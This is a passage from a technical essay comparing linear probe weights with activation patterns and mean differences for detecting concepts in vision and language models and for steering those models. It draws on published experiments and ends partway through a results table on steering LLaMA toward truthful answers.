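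In the table, more regularisation always means more errors because the covariance is known exactly. A covariance estimated from few examples understates the variance of the lowest-variance directions, and inverting it turns these underestimates into large weights. In three language models, Sadeghi and Becker found that truthfulness and sentiment were read best near λ = τ, where the AUROC on held-out examples was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. When they steered the models with directions from the same family, the best ones were closer to Δ.

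### Fewer examples than dimensions

An estimate of Σ_W from n examples has nonzero variance in at most n − 2 directions, because subtracting the two group means removes two. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* records activations with 4,096 dimensions and uses 250 pairs, or 500 activations, for each steering vector. An estimated Σ_W would therefore have zero variance in at least 3,598 directions, so it would have no inverse and the LDA filter would be undefined.

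The regularised family still exists for every λ above zero, but as λ shrinks it no longer approaches the LDA filter. Sadeghi and Becker show that it instead approaches r, the part of Δ that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations (the differences between each example and its group's mean). Since r is perpendicular to every deviation, all training examples with the concept get one score and all those without it get another. The training data are perfectly separated, but the true noise along r can be large. When there are at least as many dimensions as examples, a linear probe can normally separate any labelling of them, even a random one, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the concept.

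If some weight vector w separates the two classes, making w longer always lowers a logistic probe's cross-entropy, so without a penalty there is no finite solution. With a weak penalty on its length, the best w is finite but long. The loss on a correctly classified example is then roughly e^(−m), where m is how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary. An example whose m is lower by 5 has about 150 times the loss, so the examples nearest the boundary contribute almost all of the loss. As the penalty vanishes, the probe's direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible. A support vector machine that allows no training errors finds the same direction.

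The maximum-margin direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. It equals r if and only if every training example is equally far from the boundary. Sadeghi and Becker therefore apply their conclusions only to the closed-form family, not to weakly penalised trained probes.

### Converting such a probe to a pattern

Σw can be computed from few examples, because it is the covariance of each activation coordinate with a single score, w·x. Only inverting Σ needs many examples. The difficulty comes from using the same examples to fit the probe and to convert w into Σw.

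Multiplying the direction r by the within-class covariance estimated from the training data gives zero, so multiplying it by the total covariance gives a vector exactly along the training mean difference. A weakly penalised logistic probe on separable data produces probabilities nearly equal to the labels, so their covariance with the activations also gives the mean difference. Both conversions look perfect even if the labels are random, when the "pattern" is the difference between the averages of two arbitrary groups.

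The covariance of the activations with the weakly penalised probe's score is less predictable. The scores of training examples beyond the margin vary within each group, which adds to the pattern a term, Σ_W w, that is unrelated to the label. The direction r has the same problem on new examples, because the noise it cancelled was specific to the training set.

For a yes/no concept with labels, it is safer to estimate Δ, the change in activations with the concept, directly from the group means, and to train a separate penalised probe to read the concept, with the penalty chosen on held-out data. Estimating Δ needs no matrix inverse, and the size of the error is easy to predict. For independent examples, the expected squared length of the error is (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) times the sum of the within-class variances over all dimensions, where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes.

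The thesis measured how quickly this estimate converges in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour. It compared mean differences from random subsets with the mean difference from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, though some converged more slowly. These figures somewhat overstate convergence because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs.

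A stable Δ can still contain more than the intended concept. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction for land or water backgrounds in a vision model. They showed the model each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the differences, so that the bird itself couldn't contribute.

To find the pattern of the probe itself, for instance to learn what its score varies with, a researcher should compute the covariance between the activations and the probe's scores on examples not used for fitting. If labels are available, the researcher can compare the result with Δ from the same examples. A large angle between them means that the score also varies with something other than the concept, or that there are too few examples to tell. Any rescaling must also be undone. If each coordinate was divided by its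 standard deviation before fitting, returning to the original activation space requires dividing the weights by the standard deviations and multiplying the pattern by them.

### When the probe and the mean difference nearly agree

The LDA direction can point along the mean difference Δ even if the channels are correlated and have unequal variances. This happens whenever Δ is an eigenvector of Σ_W. The noise along Δ is then uncorrelated with the noise in all perpendicular directions, so the filter cannot use those directions to cancel it.

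Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, report that logistic-probe weights and the mean difference nearly agree in direction in two large models. They had each model answer 50 training scenarios for honesty and 50 prompts for compassion, under system prompts that asked for the trait or its opposite. They averaged the hidden states over each response and trained a logistic probe with C = 1 at every layer. The table gives the cosine between the probe's weights and the mean difference, averaged over layers.

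| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.80 is about 37 degrees. Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower value to greater overlap between the honest and dishonest activations in Qwen, so the probe's boundary rotates to classify them better.

The weighted mean difference gives a reason to expect this from a penalised probe. When the groups are far apart compared with their spread, the probe makes similarly small errors on all examples, so the examples get about equal weight and w stays near Δ. When the groups overlap, examples near the boundary get much more weight than the rest. Without a penalty, separation alone wouldn't turn the LDA filter toward Δ. Herbster and colleagues used one value of C throughout, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the agreement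 is due to the penalty. A weaker penalty might well have lowered the cosines for compassion too.

Sadeghi and Becker found much less agreement for truthfulness and sentiment. At the probe end of their family, the cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, an angle of 63 to 76 degrees. A cosine this low means much of Δ lies along directions with large within-class variance, which the inverse shrinks. Their examples were answers to many different questions and reviews of many different businesses, whereas Herbster and colleagues compared responses that the same model gave under opposite instructions. The contrast between those instructions probably produces a large Δ relative to the other variation. This explanation is tentative because the two papers also differ in their models, their concepts and how they computed the probe direction. Researchers therefore have to measure the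 agreement between a probe and a mean difference for each dataset, and even a cosine near 1 doesn't show that either vector is the direction the model uses.

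## Does the pattern recover a concept direction that is known in advance?

In image models, the pattern largely recovers the known direction. A researcher can run two versions of an image through a network, one with a concept such as a printed timestamp and one without, and subtract one activation from the other. The difference shows how the concept changes the activation, so it provides an independent standard for judging both filters and patterns. In tests on three image classifiers, patterns pointed closer to this known direction than filters did, but filters better distinguished images that contained the concept from those that didn't. Later work has found cases in which the filter and the pattern point in nearly the same direction.

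### From brain recordings to neural networks

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, applied the distinction between filters and patterns to neural networks. Many methods for explaining an image classifier use its gradient, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each pixel. For a linear classifier the gradient is the weight vector, so these methods show the filter. Kindermans and colleagues instead computed a pattern for every neuron by regressing each of its inputs on its output, as in Theorem 1. They tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, adding noise to the images. Heat maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values got worse as the noise grew, while those from patterns changed much less. But maps from a modified version of the weights were also robust to the noise, and the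 correct map was unknown. Kindermans and colleagues therefore called for benchmarks in which the relevant component is known.

*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a method called PatternNet. It works back from an output neuron to the pixels, layer by layer, like a gradient computation, but uses each neuron's pattern in place of its weights. This produces an image of the signal that the output neuron detected.

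Many neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Their weights need to cancel noise only for inputs that give a positive output, so PatternNet estimates one pattern for these inputs and another for the rest.

To test the patterns, the 2017 paper used VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. For each neuron, the researchers subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well a linear readout of the remainder could still predict the neuron's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict little. The weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers they did hardly better than random directions. The patterns did much better in every layer. Part of this success is guaranteed, because subtracting a linear pattern leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with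 the output, at least on the data used to fit it. The poor result for the weights is more informative, since it suggests that the neurons of a real network cancel a lot of noise.

A second test covered the whole network. The researchers blanked out image patches in the order of importance each method assigned them, and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence fell. It fell fastest by a wide margin with the two-part patterns, but a single linear pattern per neuron did worse than the weights. A better estimate of each neuron's signal therefore doesn't guarantee a better explanation of the network. Neither test compares a pattern with a direction known in advance.

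### Inserting a concept into images

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared decoder weights and patterns with a known concept direction. Both are ways to estimate a concept activation vector (CAV), which is meant to point from activations without a concept towards activations with it. Researchers usually use the weights of a linear support vector machine as the CAV, and sometimes those of a logistic, ridge or lasso regression. The paper calls all of these filter CAVs. Its alternative, the pattern CAV, comes from regressing each activation coordinate on the concept label. For a yes/no label, this gives the mean difference Δ.

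They prepared three datasets. In ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images. In a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, where the task is to predict the child's age group, they brightened 20% of the images in one of the five groups. A network can use the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut to predict the class. The third dataset, FunnyBirds, consists of synthetic pictures of birds in ten classes. The birds in each class share one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and their other parts are random, so a network can only recognise the class by that part.

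Pahde and colleagues trained three network architectures, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, on each dataset. For each test image, they defined the true direction as the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. In FunnyBirds, they removed the concept by replacing the defining part with a random alternative. They then computed the cosine between the CAV and each image's true direction, and averaged these cosines over all the images.

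### Alignment and separation in each layer

In VGG16, the pattern had a significantly higher cosine with the true direction than the SVM weights did at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, but the SVM weights had a higher AUROC for detecting the concept. The other two architectures and the other three kinds of filter showed the same trends. Pahde and colleagues also found that the neurons with the largest entries in the pattern's timestamp CAV responded to timestamps, whereas those with the largest entries in the filter's CAV included some that responded to unrelated features.

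The comparison somewhat favours the pattern, because the standard is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. If both groups consisted of the same pairs of images, the mean difference would exactly equal the average of the true directions. The pattern could still have failed if the timestamp had changed the activations differently in every image, because no single vector would have aligned well with all the changes.

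The AUROC results mean that a researcher can't use detection performance to choose the vector that best describes the change. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also finds that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a CAV captures the intended concept. It proposes additional measures, including segmentation scores and robustness to altered copies of the images.

### Changing the scale of a feature

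Suppose we multiply one activation coordinate by γ. The concept now changes this coordinate γ times as much, so the coordinate's entry in both the true direction and the pattern is multiplied by γ. Its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression is instead divided by γ. This keeps the product of weight and activation the same, so the scores and the loss don't change and the rescaled weights are still optimal.

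In the heartbeat example, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.71 between them. Multiplying channel 1 by 10 changes neither the concept nor the decoder's accuracy. The pattern becomes (10, 0), which has the same direction, but the filter becomes (0.1, −1) and the cosine drops to 0.10.

This makes a filter's direction depend on preprocessing, which many CAV studies ignore. Pahde and colleagues tried centring the activations, dividing them by their maximum, and doing both. Dividing by the maximum brought the filters closer to the true direction in the last convolutional layer, but the patterns remained closer under every kind of preprocessing.

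### How a tilted vector can reverse a sensitivity score

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) checks whether a classifier's output depends on a concept. For each image with the concept, it computes g·h, where g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation and h is the concept activation vector (CAV). A positive value means that a small step along h raises the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of images with a positive value, so 0.5 indicates no consistent influence and 1 indicates a consistently positive influence.

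A two-channel example shows what happens when h is a filter. The concept raises both channels equally, so the pattern is (1, 1). The noise is uncorrelated, with variance 2 in one channel and 1 in the other. The LDA filter divides each entry of the pattern by that channel's noise variance, so it gives the noisier channel less weight than the pattern does.

| Vector h | Sensitivity of a classifier with weights (1, −1) | Sensitivity of a classifier with weights (1, −0.8) |
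|---|---|---|
| Pattern (1, 1) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Filter (0.5, 1), channel 1 noisier | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Filter (1, 0.5), channel 2 noisier | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first classifier ignores the concept, but when its sensitivity is measured with a filter, it appears to depend on the concept, negatively or positively according to which channel has more noise. The second classifier responds positively to the concept. Its TCAV score should be 1, since a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, but with the filter (0.5, 1) the score is 0. Pahde and colleagues demonstrated the effect of noise on the first classifier's measured sensitivity by rotating the noise direction. The sensitivity stayed at zero for the pattern but varied with the angle for the filter.

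In FunnyBirds, the networks have to use the concept that defines each class, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues report this distance, which can be at most 0.5. The pattern reached the maximum in all three architectures, while the filters reached it only in ResNet18. In VGG16, the filter's response to noise elsewhere in the picture sometimes outweighed its response to a wing and made the overall sensitivity negative. A score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so the measure can't detect a complete reversal.

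### Removing a learned shortcut

The second application is class artifact compensation (ClArC), a family of methods meant to stop a classifier from using a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues used a version called Right Reason ClArC, which trains the network for ten more epochs with an added penalty, (g·h)², that pushes the gradient towards a right angle with the CAV.

The penalty works only if h is the direction in which the shortcut changes the activation. In the heartbeat example, classifier weights of (1, 1) are at a right angle to the filter (1, −1), so a penalty that used the filter would be zero. But the concept changes the activation along (1, 0), so the classifier's output still rises by one whenever the concept appears.

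To test how well the correction worked, Pahde and colleagues inserted the timestamp or the extra brightness into every test image. A network that still relies on the shortcut will misclassify many of these images. This is a fairer test than the cosine because the accuracy doesn't depend on which direction is chosen as the true one. The table also gives the accuracy on clean images, which a correction should not lower.

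| Network and dataset | Altered images, uncorrected | Altered images, best of four filters | Altered images, pattern | Clean images, uncorrected → pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Bone Age | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.78 |
| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.80 |
| ResNet18, Bone Age | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
| ResNet18, ISIC2019 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.76 |
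| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC2019 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 → 0.86 |

Correction with the pattern did best in five of the six cases, although it lowered clean accuracy by 8 points for ResNet18 on ISIC2019 and by 5 for EfficientNet-B0 on Bone Age. The largest gain was for VGG16 on ISIC2019, where the share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp region fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, and only to 0.54 with the best filter. Even in this case, a filter did better on one measure. The distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, computed with the true direction, was 0.07 after correction with logistic regression and 0.10 with the pattern.

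ResNet18 on Bone Age is the exception in the table. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may correlate with the direction of the brightness change. Such correlations are common when nobody has inserted the concept by hand. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, separately trained CAVs for smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth are very similar because these features often occur together.

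The gains were much smaller for shortcuts that already existed in ISIC2019. Correcting for band-aids raised VGG16's accuracy on images with a pasted-in band-aid from 0.75 to 0.79 with the pattern and to 0.78 with the best filters. In EfficientNet-B0, correcting with the pattern lowered this accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79. Pahde and colleagues point out that band-aids had little effect on this network before correction, and that their automatic method for cutting out and pasting the band-aids makes errors.

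More recent work supports using the mean difference for this purpose. Fel and colleagues trained a vision model on pictures in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. They penalised the model's dependence on the background, using a mean difference computed from pairs of images and updated every 100 training steps. When they trained the whole model and applied the penalty at its last layer, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. The mean difference worked better than the probes they tried.

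### Few images and many dimensions

The filter and the pattern don't always differ this much. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computed CAVs by subtracting the mean of all images from the mean of the concept images, which gives the direction of Δ. It compared these CAVs with SVM weights in seven image networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones. The average cosine between the two was 0.81 to 0.90, and their TCAV scores led to similar conclusions in the examples it examined. The mean difference also classified images slightly more accurately than the SVM weights in six of the seven networks, whereas the filters separated the classes better in the experiments of Pahde and colleagues.

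The small number of images probably explains both results. The layers had 140,000 to 900,000 activations on average, far more than the number of images, so most of the images become support vectors, the examples that determine an SVM's boundary. The SVM then averages over most of the data, much as the mean difference does, and has too few examples to learn which noise to cancel.

The two vectors could agree without either being close to the true direction, which was unknown here, because both came from the same 120 images and so share much of their sampling error. When Schmalwasser and colleagues drew new random images, the SVM weights for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.22 to 0.45 between draws. The average for the mean differences was 0.60 to 0.83, but this overstates their stability because the concept images stayed the same.

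### Directions built from the class boundary

In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) proposes a third kind of direction. The method finds pairs of activations, one from each class, that lie close together across the boundary. It scales the difference within each pair to length 1, then finds the vector with the highest average cosine to these differences. Averaging the unscaled differences over all possible pairs would give Δ. By using only the closest pairs, the method relies on the examples hardest to tell apart, as a weakly penalised probe does.

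Walker tested the boundary vectors on a small network trained on handwritten digits, where each vector leads from one digit to another. In almost all cases, a small step along the boundary vector raised the network's score for the target digit more than a step along the classifier's weights did. Turning a 0 into a 2 also took a smaller push along the boundary vector, even for activations far from the boundary. The boundary vectors were also more consistent with one another than the weights were. Adding the vector from digit A to B to the vector from B to C more often gave something close to the vector from A to C. In a larger network trained on photographs, the method found fewer close pairs in the later layers, so the vectors there depend on less data.

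These results make boundary vectors a serious alternative to filters for changing a network's output. But Walker did not compare boundary vectors with the mean difference or test them on images with and without an inserted concept. The concepts were also the classes that the network had learned to distinguish, so a vector could have a large effect on the output because it follows the network's decision weights rather than the change that a concept makes in the activations.

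## Why can a good probe direction be a bad direction to push along?

Pushing an activation along a probe's weights raises the probe's score more than a push of the same length in any other direction. But part of that push changes channels that the concept doesn't affect and that the probe uses only to cancel noise. A push along the pattern has to be longer to raise the score by the same amount, but it resembles a change that occurs in the data. The pattern therefore seems like the better direction for steering, though the mathematics of filters and patterns doesn't prove this, because the effect of a push also depends on how later layers respond.

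### The shortest push

Let δ be the vector that steering adds to the activation. The probe's score then rises by w·δ. Many different pushes give the same rise c, and the shortest of them is the one that minimises δ·δ subject to w·δ = c. At the minimum, the gradient of δ·δ must be a multiple of the gradient of w·δ. Otherwise a small sideways step could shorten δ without changing the score. The two gradients are 2δ and w, so

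2δ = kw

for some number k, the Lagrange multiplier. The shortest push therefore points along the filter, and the condition w·δ = c fixes its size:

δ = c w/(w·w).

This is a minimum because δ·δ is convex and the constraint is linear.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, proved a version of this result and built a steering method on it. They train a probe at each layer to predict a property of the text, such as toxicity. As the model generates text, the method computes the probe's score at each chosen layer and does nothing if the score is within an allowed range. Otherwise, it adds the shortest vector that brings the score back to the edge of the range. This vector is always a multiple of w. They minimise its length to keep the activation close to the original, as a proxy for preserving text quality.

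A push along the pattern has to be 1/cos θ times as long, where θ is the angle between the filter and the pattern. With the median cosines that Mehrafarin and Konstas measured, that would be 3.3 times as long for LLaMA and 4.3 times for Qwen.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) also evaluates a direction by the ordinary distance needed to cross the boundary between two classes, yet it proves that the mean difference is optimal. The proof assumes that the separating direction is a principal axis of the activations. Under that assumption, multiplying the filter by the covariance only rescales it, so the filter and the pattern point in the same direction.

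### The least unusual push

Ordinary length treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A push of length 1 is small where examples typically differ by 10 and large where they differ by 0.1. The Mahalanobis length corrects for this by measuring the push in the data's own standard deviations:

√(δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ).

For a single channel, the Mahalanobis length of a push is its size divided by the channel's standard deviation. If the activations in a group are Gaussian, all points at the same Mahalanobis distance from the group's mean have the same probability density. *Genesis Steering* uses the same property for the wider class of elliptical distributions.

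To find the push that is shortest by this measure, minimise δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ under the same condition, w·δ = c. Its gradient is 2Σ_W⁻¹δ, so the multiplier equation becomes 2Σ_W⁻¹δ = kw. Multiplying by Σ_W and fixing the size as before gives

δ = c Σ_W w/(wᵀΣ_W w).

For the LDA filter, Σ_W w is the mean difference Δ, so the least unusual push points along the pattern. When c equals the gap between the two groups' mean scores, the push is exactly Δ. Its length in standard deviations is c divided by the score's within-group standard deviation.

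For any other filter w, we get the pattern Σw only if we measure length with the total covariance Σ. The choice between Σw and Δ may matter little in practice, because Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of 0.99 between them across 150 probes on language models.

They also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for both the pattern and the mean difference. A push along the weights therefore depends more on which questions were used than a push along the pattern or the mean difference.

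### A score gain of 3

In the two-channel Gaussian example, the filter is (1, 2), the mean difference is (3, 0), and the groups' mean scores differ by 3. The table compares the two pushes that close this gap.

| | Along the filter | Along the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Push δ | (0.6, 1.2) | (3, 0) |
| Gain in probe score | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary length | 1.34 | 3 |
| Length in within-class standard deviations | 5.6 | 4.6 |

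The filter push gets only 0.6 of its score gain from channel 1 and the other 2.4 from channel 2. Channel 2 has the same average with and without the concept, yet the push moves it by 3.1 of its standard deviations (each 0.39).

Suppose we start at the mean of the examples without the concept, (−1.5, 0). The pattern push lands on the mean of the examples with it, (1.5, 0), while the filter push lands on (−0.9, 1.2). The probe gives both points a score of 1.5, but the second point is 3.1 standard deviations from the mean of the group with the concept. Fewer than 1% of that group's examples are that far from the centre.

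*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance to decide how hard to push. It takes the largest push that keeps the activation within a set distance of the examples with the concept. If no push along the direction reaches that region, it can use the one that comes closest. In our example, the line along the filter never gets closer than 2.6 standard deviations to the centre of the group, whereas the line along the pattern passes through the centre.

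### What later layers respond to

The probe isn't part of the model, so its score affects nothing by itself. To predict what a push does, choose a measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds of a true answer over a false one, and let g be its gradient with respect to the activation. To first order, meaning for pushes small enough that g stays nearly constant, the behaviour changes by

g·δ.

The next table applies this to the two pushes, treating the later layers as linear. Both pushes raise the probe's score by 3 in every row.

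| Gradient g | Change from the filter push (0.6, 1.2) | Change from the pattern push (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), same as the probe | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0), channel 1 only | 0.6 | 3 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 6 |
| (1, −1) | −0.6 | 3 |
| (0, 1), channel 2 only | 1.2 | 0 |

In the first row, later layers read the concept with the probe's own filter. The filter push then achieves the same change with less than half the length, and no other direction produces more change per unit of length. This case is plausible because a later layer that detects the concept receives the same noise as the probe and would also benefit from cancelling it. The tests on VGG-16 suggested that neurons in image networks cancel a lot of noise.

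In the third and fourth rows, the probe score rises by 3 but the behaviour stays the same or moves the wrong way, so a higher score need not mean the behaviour has changed as intended.

In the last row, pushing along the pattern does nothing because g·a is zero. The concept itself also changes the activation by a, and so the behaviour by g·a, which means this model's behaviour doesn't depend on the concept through this activation. When the behaviour does depend on it, a small push along the pattern changes the behaviour in the same direction as the concept would. I think this is the best argument for steering with the pattern, since g·w can have either sign whatever g·a is, so a push along the filter could change the behaviour in the opposite direction. The argument holds only to first order, and only if the estimated pattern contains nothing but the concept. The pattern also isn't necessarily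 the most efficient direction.

### The missing premise

The claim that filters steer badly therefore needs a further premise, either about what later layers respond to or about side effects.

The premise about later layers is that behaviour responds more to a push along the pattern than to an equally long push along the filter. A researcher can test this by computing g with backpropagation at many activations and comparing its cosine with the pattern to its cosine with the filter. Another test is to make small pushes of equal length in both directions and compare the changes in behaviour. Measuring the probe's score after the push doesn't test the premise, because a push along w raises that score by construction.

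Sadeghi and Becker test a strong version of this premise, in which behaviour responds only to the part of the push along Δ. The effect is then proportional to the length of the push times its cosine with Δ. This rule predicts fairly well which directions in their family steer best.

The premise about side effects is that a filter push disturbs the rest of the model more for the same change in behaviour. One might expect this because the model learned from ordinary activations and could respond erratically to unusual ones. For small pushes, Sadeghi and Becker note that their side effect, the change in predictions on unrelated text, grows with the square of the push's strength. We can therefore approximate it by δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If F has an inverse, the multiplier calculation gives the push with the smallest side effect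 for a given change in behaviour:

δ ∝ F⁻¹g.

If later layers read with the probe's filter w, this direction is w when the predictions are equally sensitive in all directions, and the pattern Σw when their sensitivity F is proportional to Σ⁻¹. Preferring the least unusual push therefore assumes that the model is most sensitive in the directions where its activations vary least. To check this, a researcher could push in many random directions and see whether the push's ordinary length or its length in standard deviations better predicts the side effect.

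*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets up a similar problem, but minimises the change along other meaningful directions. It keeps the activation's length constant and fixes how closely the steered activation must align with a target direction. The best push again depends on which changes count as damage.

Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as far along the probe end of their family as along Δ before reaching the same side effect on unrelated text, so their measurements don't suggest that probe directions are unusually disruptive. The probe directions steered weakly because their cosine with Δ was low, and the extra distance didn't make up for that. This favours the explanation that later layers respond mostly to the mean difference. It doesn't rule out greater damage to text about the concept itself, because they measured the side effect only on unrelated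 sentences.

### When the score and the behaviour separate

The guarantee in *LiSeCo* covers only the probe's score, not the text. To extend it to the text, Cheng and Amo Alonso must make what they call a rather strict assumption, that a function of the activation determines the property of the output and that the probe captures this function. Their method still reduced toxicity and negative sentiment about as well as other steering methods in three language models, so pushing along a filter can work.

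In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a logistic probe and the mean difference each separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1. But adding the mean difference to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues think the mean difference captured the wording of the prompts rather than the mechanism behind refusals. The pattern is therefore no safer to push along than the filter when the two groups differ in more than the concept.

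They also built a direction from the model's output weights, by contrasting cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones. Adding it lowered the share of invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. This direction also separated the questions almost perfectly, although its cosine with the mean difference was only 0.11. So directions that detect a concept equally well can be nearly perpendicular and have opposite effects on behaviour. A high AUROC means that w·x follows the label in the data, but it does not constrain g.

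Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a known controlling direction didn't show whether a behaviour could be steered. Independently built directions were close to perpendicular even for the formatting of JSON output, a behaviour that they could control completely. The only reliable check was to push along a direction and measure the behaviour.

### Training a model to ignore a concept

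The argument for the pattern is stronger when the aim is to make a classifier ignore a concept. As we saw with learned shortcuts, the gradient g then has to be orthogonal to the pattern, and being orthogonal to the filter isn't enough. This requirement doesn't depend on any assumption about later layers, because training controls g.

In the appendix to their work on birds and backgrounds, Fel and colleagues place the filter and the pattern in one family. For a direction v of length 1, let R be the correlation of the score v·x with the label, and V the variance of that score. The family consists of the directions that maximise

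R²V^γ,

where γ sets how much the variance counts. At γ = 0 only prediction counts, and the result is the least-squares filter. At γ = 1 and with groups of equal size, R²V equals (v·Δ)²/4, which is largest along the mean difference. As γ grows further, the direction turns toward the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. In the two-channel example, the filter has the higher R² (0.84 against 0.69), but the variance along it is only 0.53, compared with 3.27 along the pattern.

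Fel and colleagues then trained classifiers on a vision model's fixed activations, penalising their reliance on the background along different directions. The table gives the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

| Penalised direction | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Least-squares filter (γ = 0) | 61–63% |
| Logistic probe | about 80% |
| Mean difference (γ = 1) | about 90% |

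Accuracy stayed near its best for γ between 1 and 2 and fell as the direction approached the principal component. For a nonlinear classifier, γ = 1.5 did about 1.5 points better than the mean difference. Fel and colleagues explain the filter's poor result by its low variance. The penalty then acts on directions in which activations vary little, and the classifier can still use the high-variance ones. If the later layers of a language model also rely mainly on high-variance directions, pushing along a filter would have little effect on those layers. But the experiment used new classifiers on a vision model's activations, so it supports this only indirectly.

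### Encoders and decoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. Each feature has separate encoder and decoder vectors, e and d. The SAE uses e·x to compute how active the feature is, then adds d to the rebuilt activation in proportion. Fel and colleagues identify the encoder with the filter and the decoder with the pattern, and they recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify its direction.

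An example with two made-up features shows why encoder and decoder vectors differ. The decoder vectors are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). To read feature 1 without interference from feature 2, the encoder must satisfy e₁·d₁ = 1 and e₁·d₂ = 0, which gives e₁ = (1, −0.75). The matching conditions for feature 2 give e₂ = (0, 1.25). Like the heartbeat filter, e₁ has a negative weight on channel 2 even though feature 1 never changes that channel.

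Suppose we want to raise the reading of feature 1 by one. The shortest push that does this is (0.64, −0.48), which points along the feature's encoder, but it also lowers the reading of feature 2 by 0.6. Adding the decoder vector (1, 0) raises feature 1 by the same amount and leaves feature 2 unchanged. Pushing along a filter for one concept can likewise disturb the readings of others when their patterns overlap.

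In this idealised linear setting, each encoder vector equals its decoder vector only if the decoder vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Encoder and decoder vectors also differ in trained SAEs. Fel and colleagues point to feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to inputs that a more specific feature already covers. The encoder vector turns away from the directions of features that occur together with its own, while the decoder vector doesn't.

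Even if we know which vector writes a feature, we still don't know whether later layers use it. Galeone and colleagues found an SAE feature that was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. When they amplified it by up to 50 times, the model refused no more often than before.

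## Which direction steers language models better in experiments?

In most comparisons, the mean difference steers a language model better than a probe's weights do. The gap was probably inflated in the two best-known early experiments, because they steered more strongly along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker later compared directions with side effects held equal and still found that the best direction for steering is closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing is. But the mean difference often isn't the best steering direction, and for some concepts a good probe steers almost as well.

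### Truthful answers from attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA 7B answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They steered the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. For every head they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones, and they kept the heads with the most accurate probes. At each generated token, they added the vector

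ασv

to each selected head's output. Here v is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v, and α is the strength.

They compared two choices of v, the probe's weights and the mean difference, and picked the best α for each. A judge model rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The score is the fraction of answers rated true times the fraction rated informative, so a model can't score well by always declining to answer. The last column gives the change in the model's predictions on ordinary web text, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing changes.

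| Direction | α | True and informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
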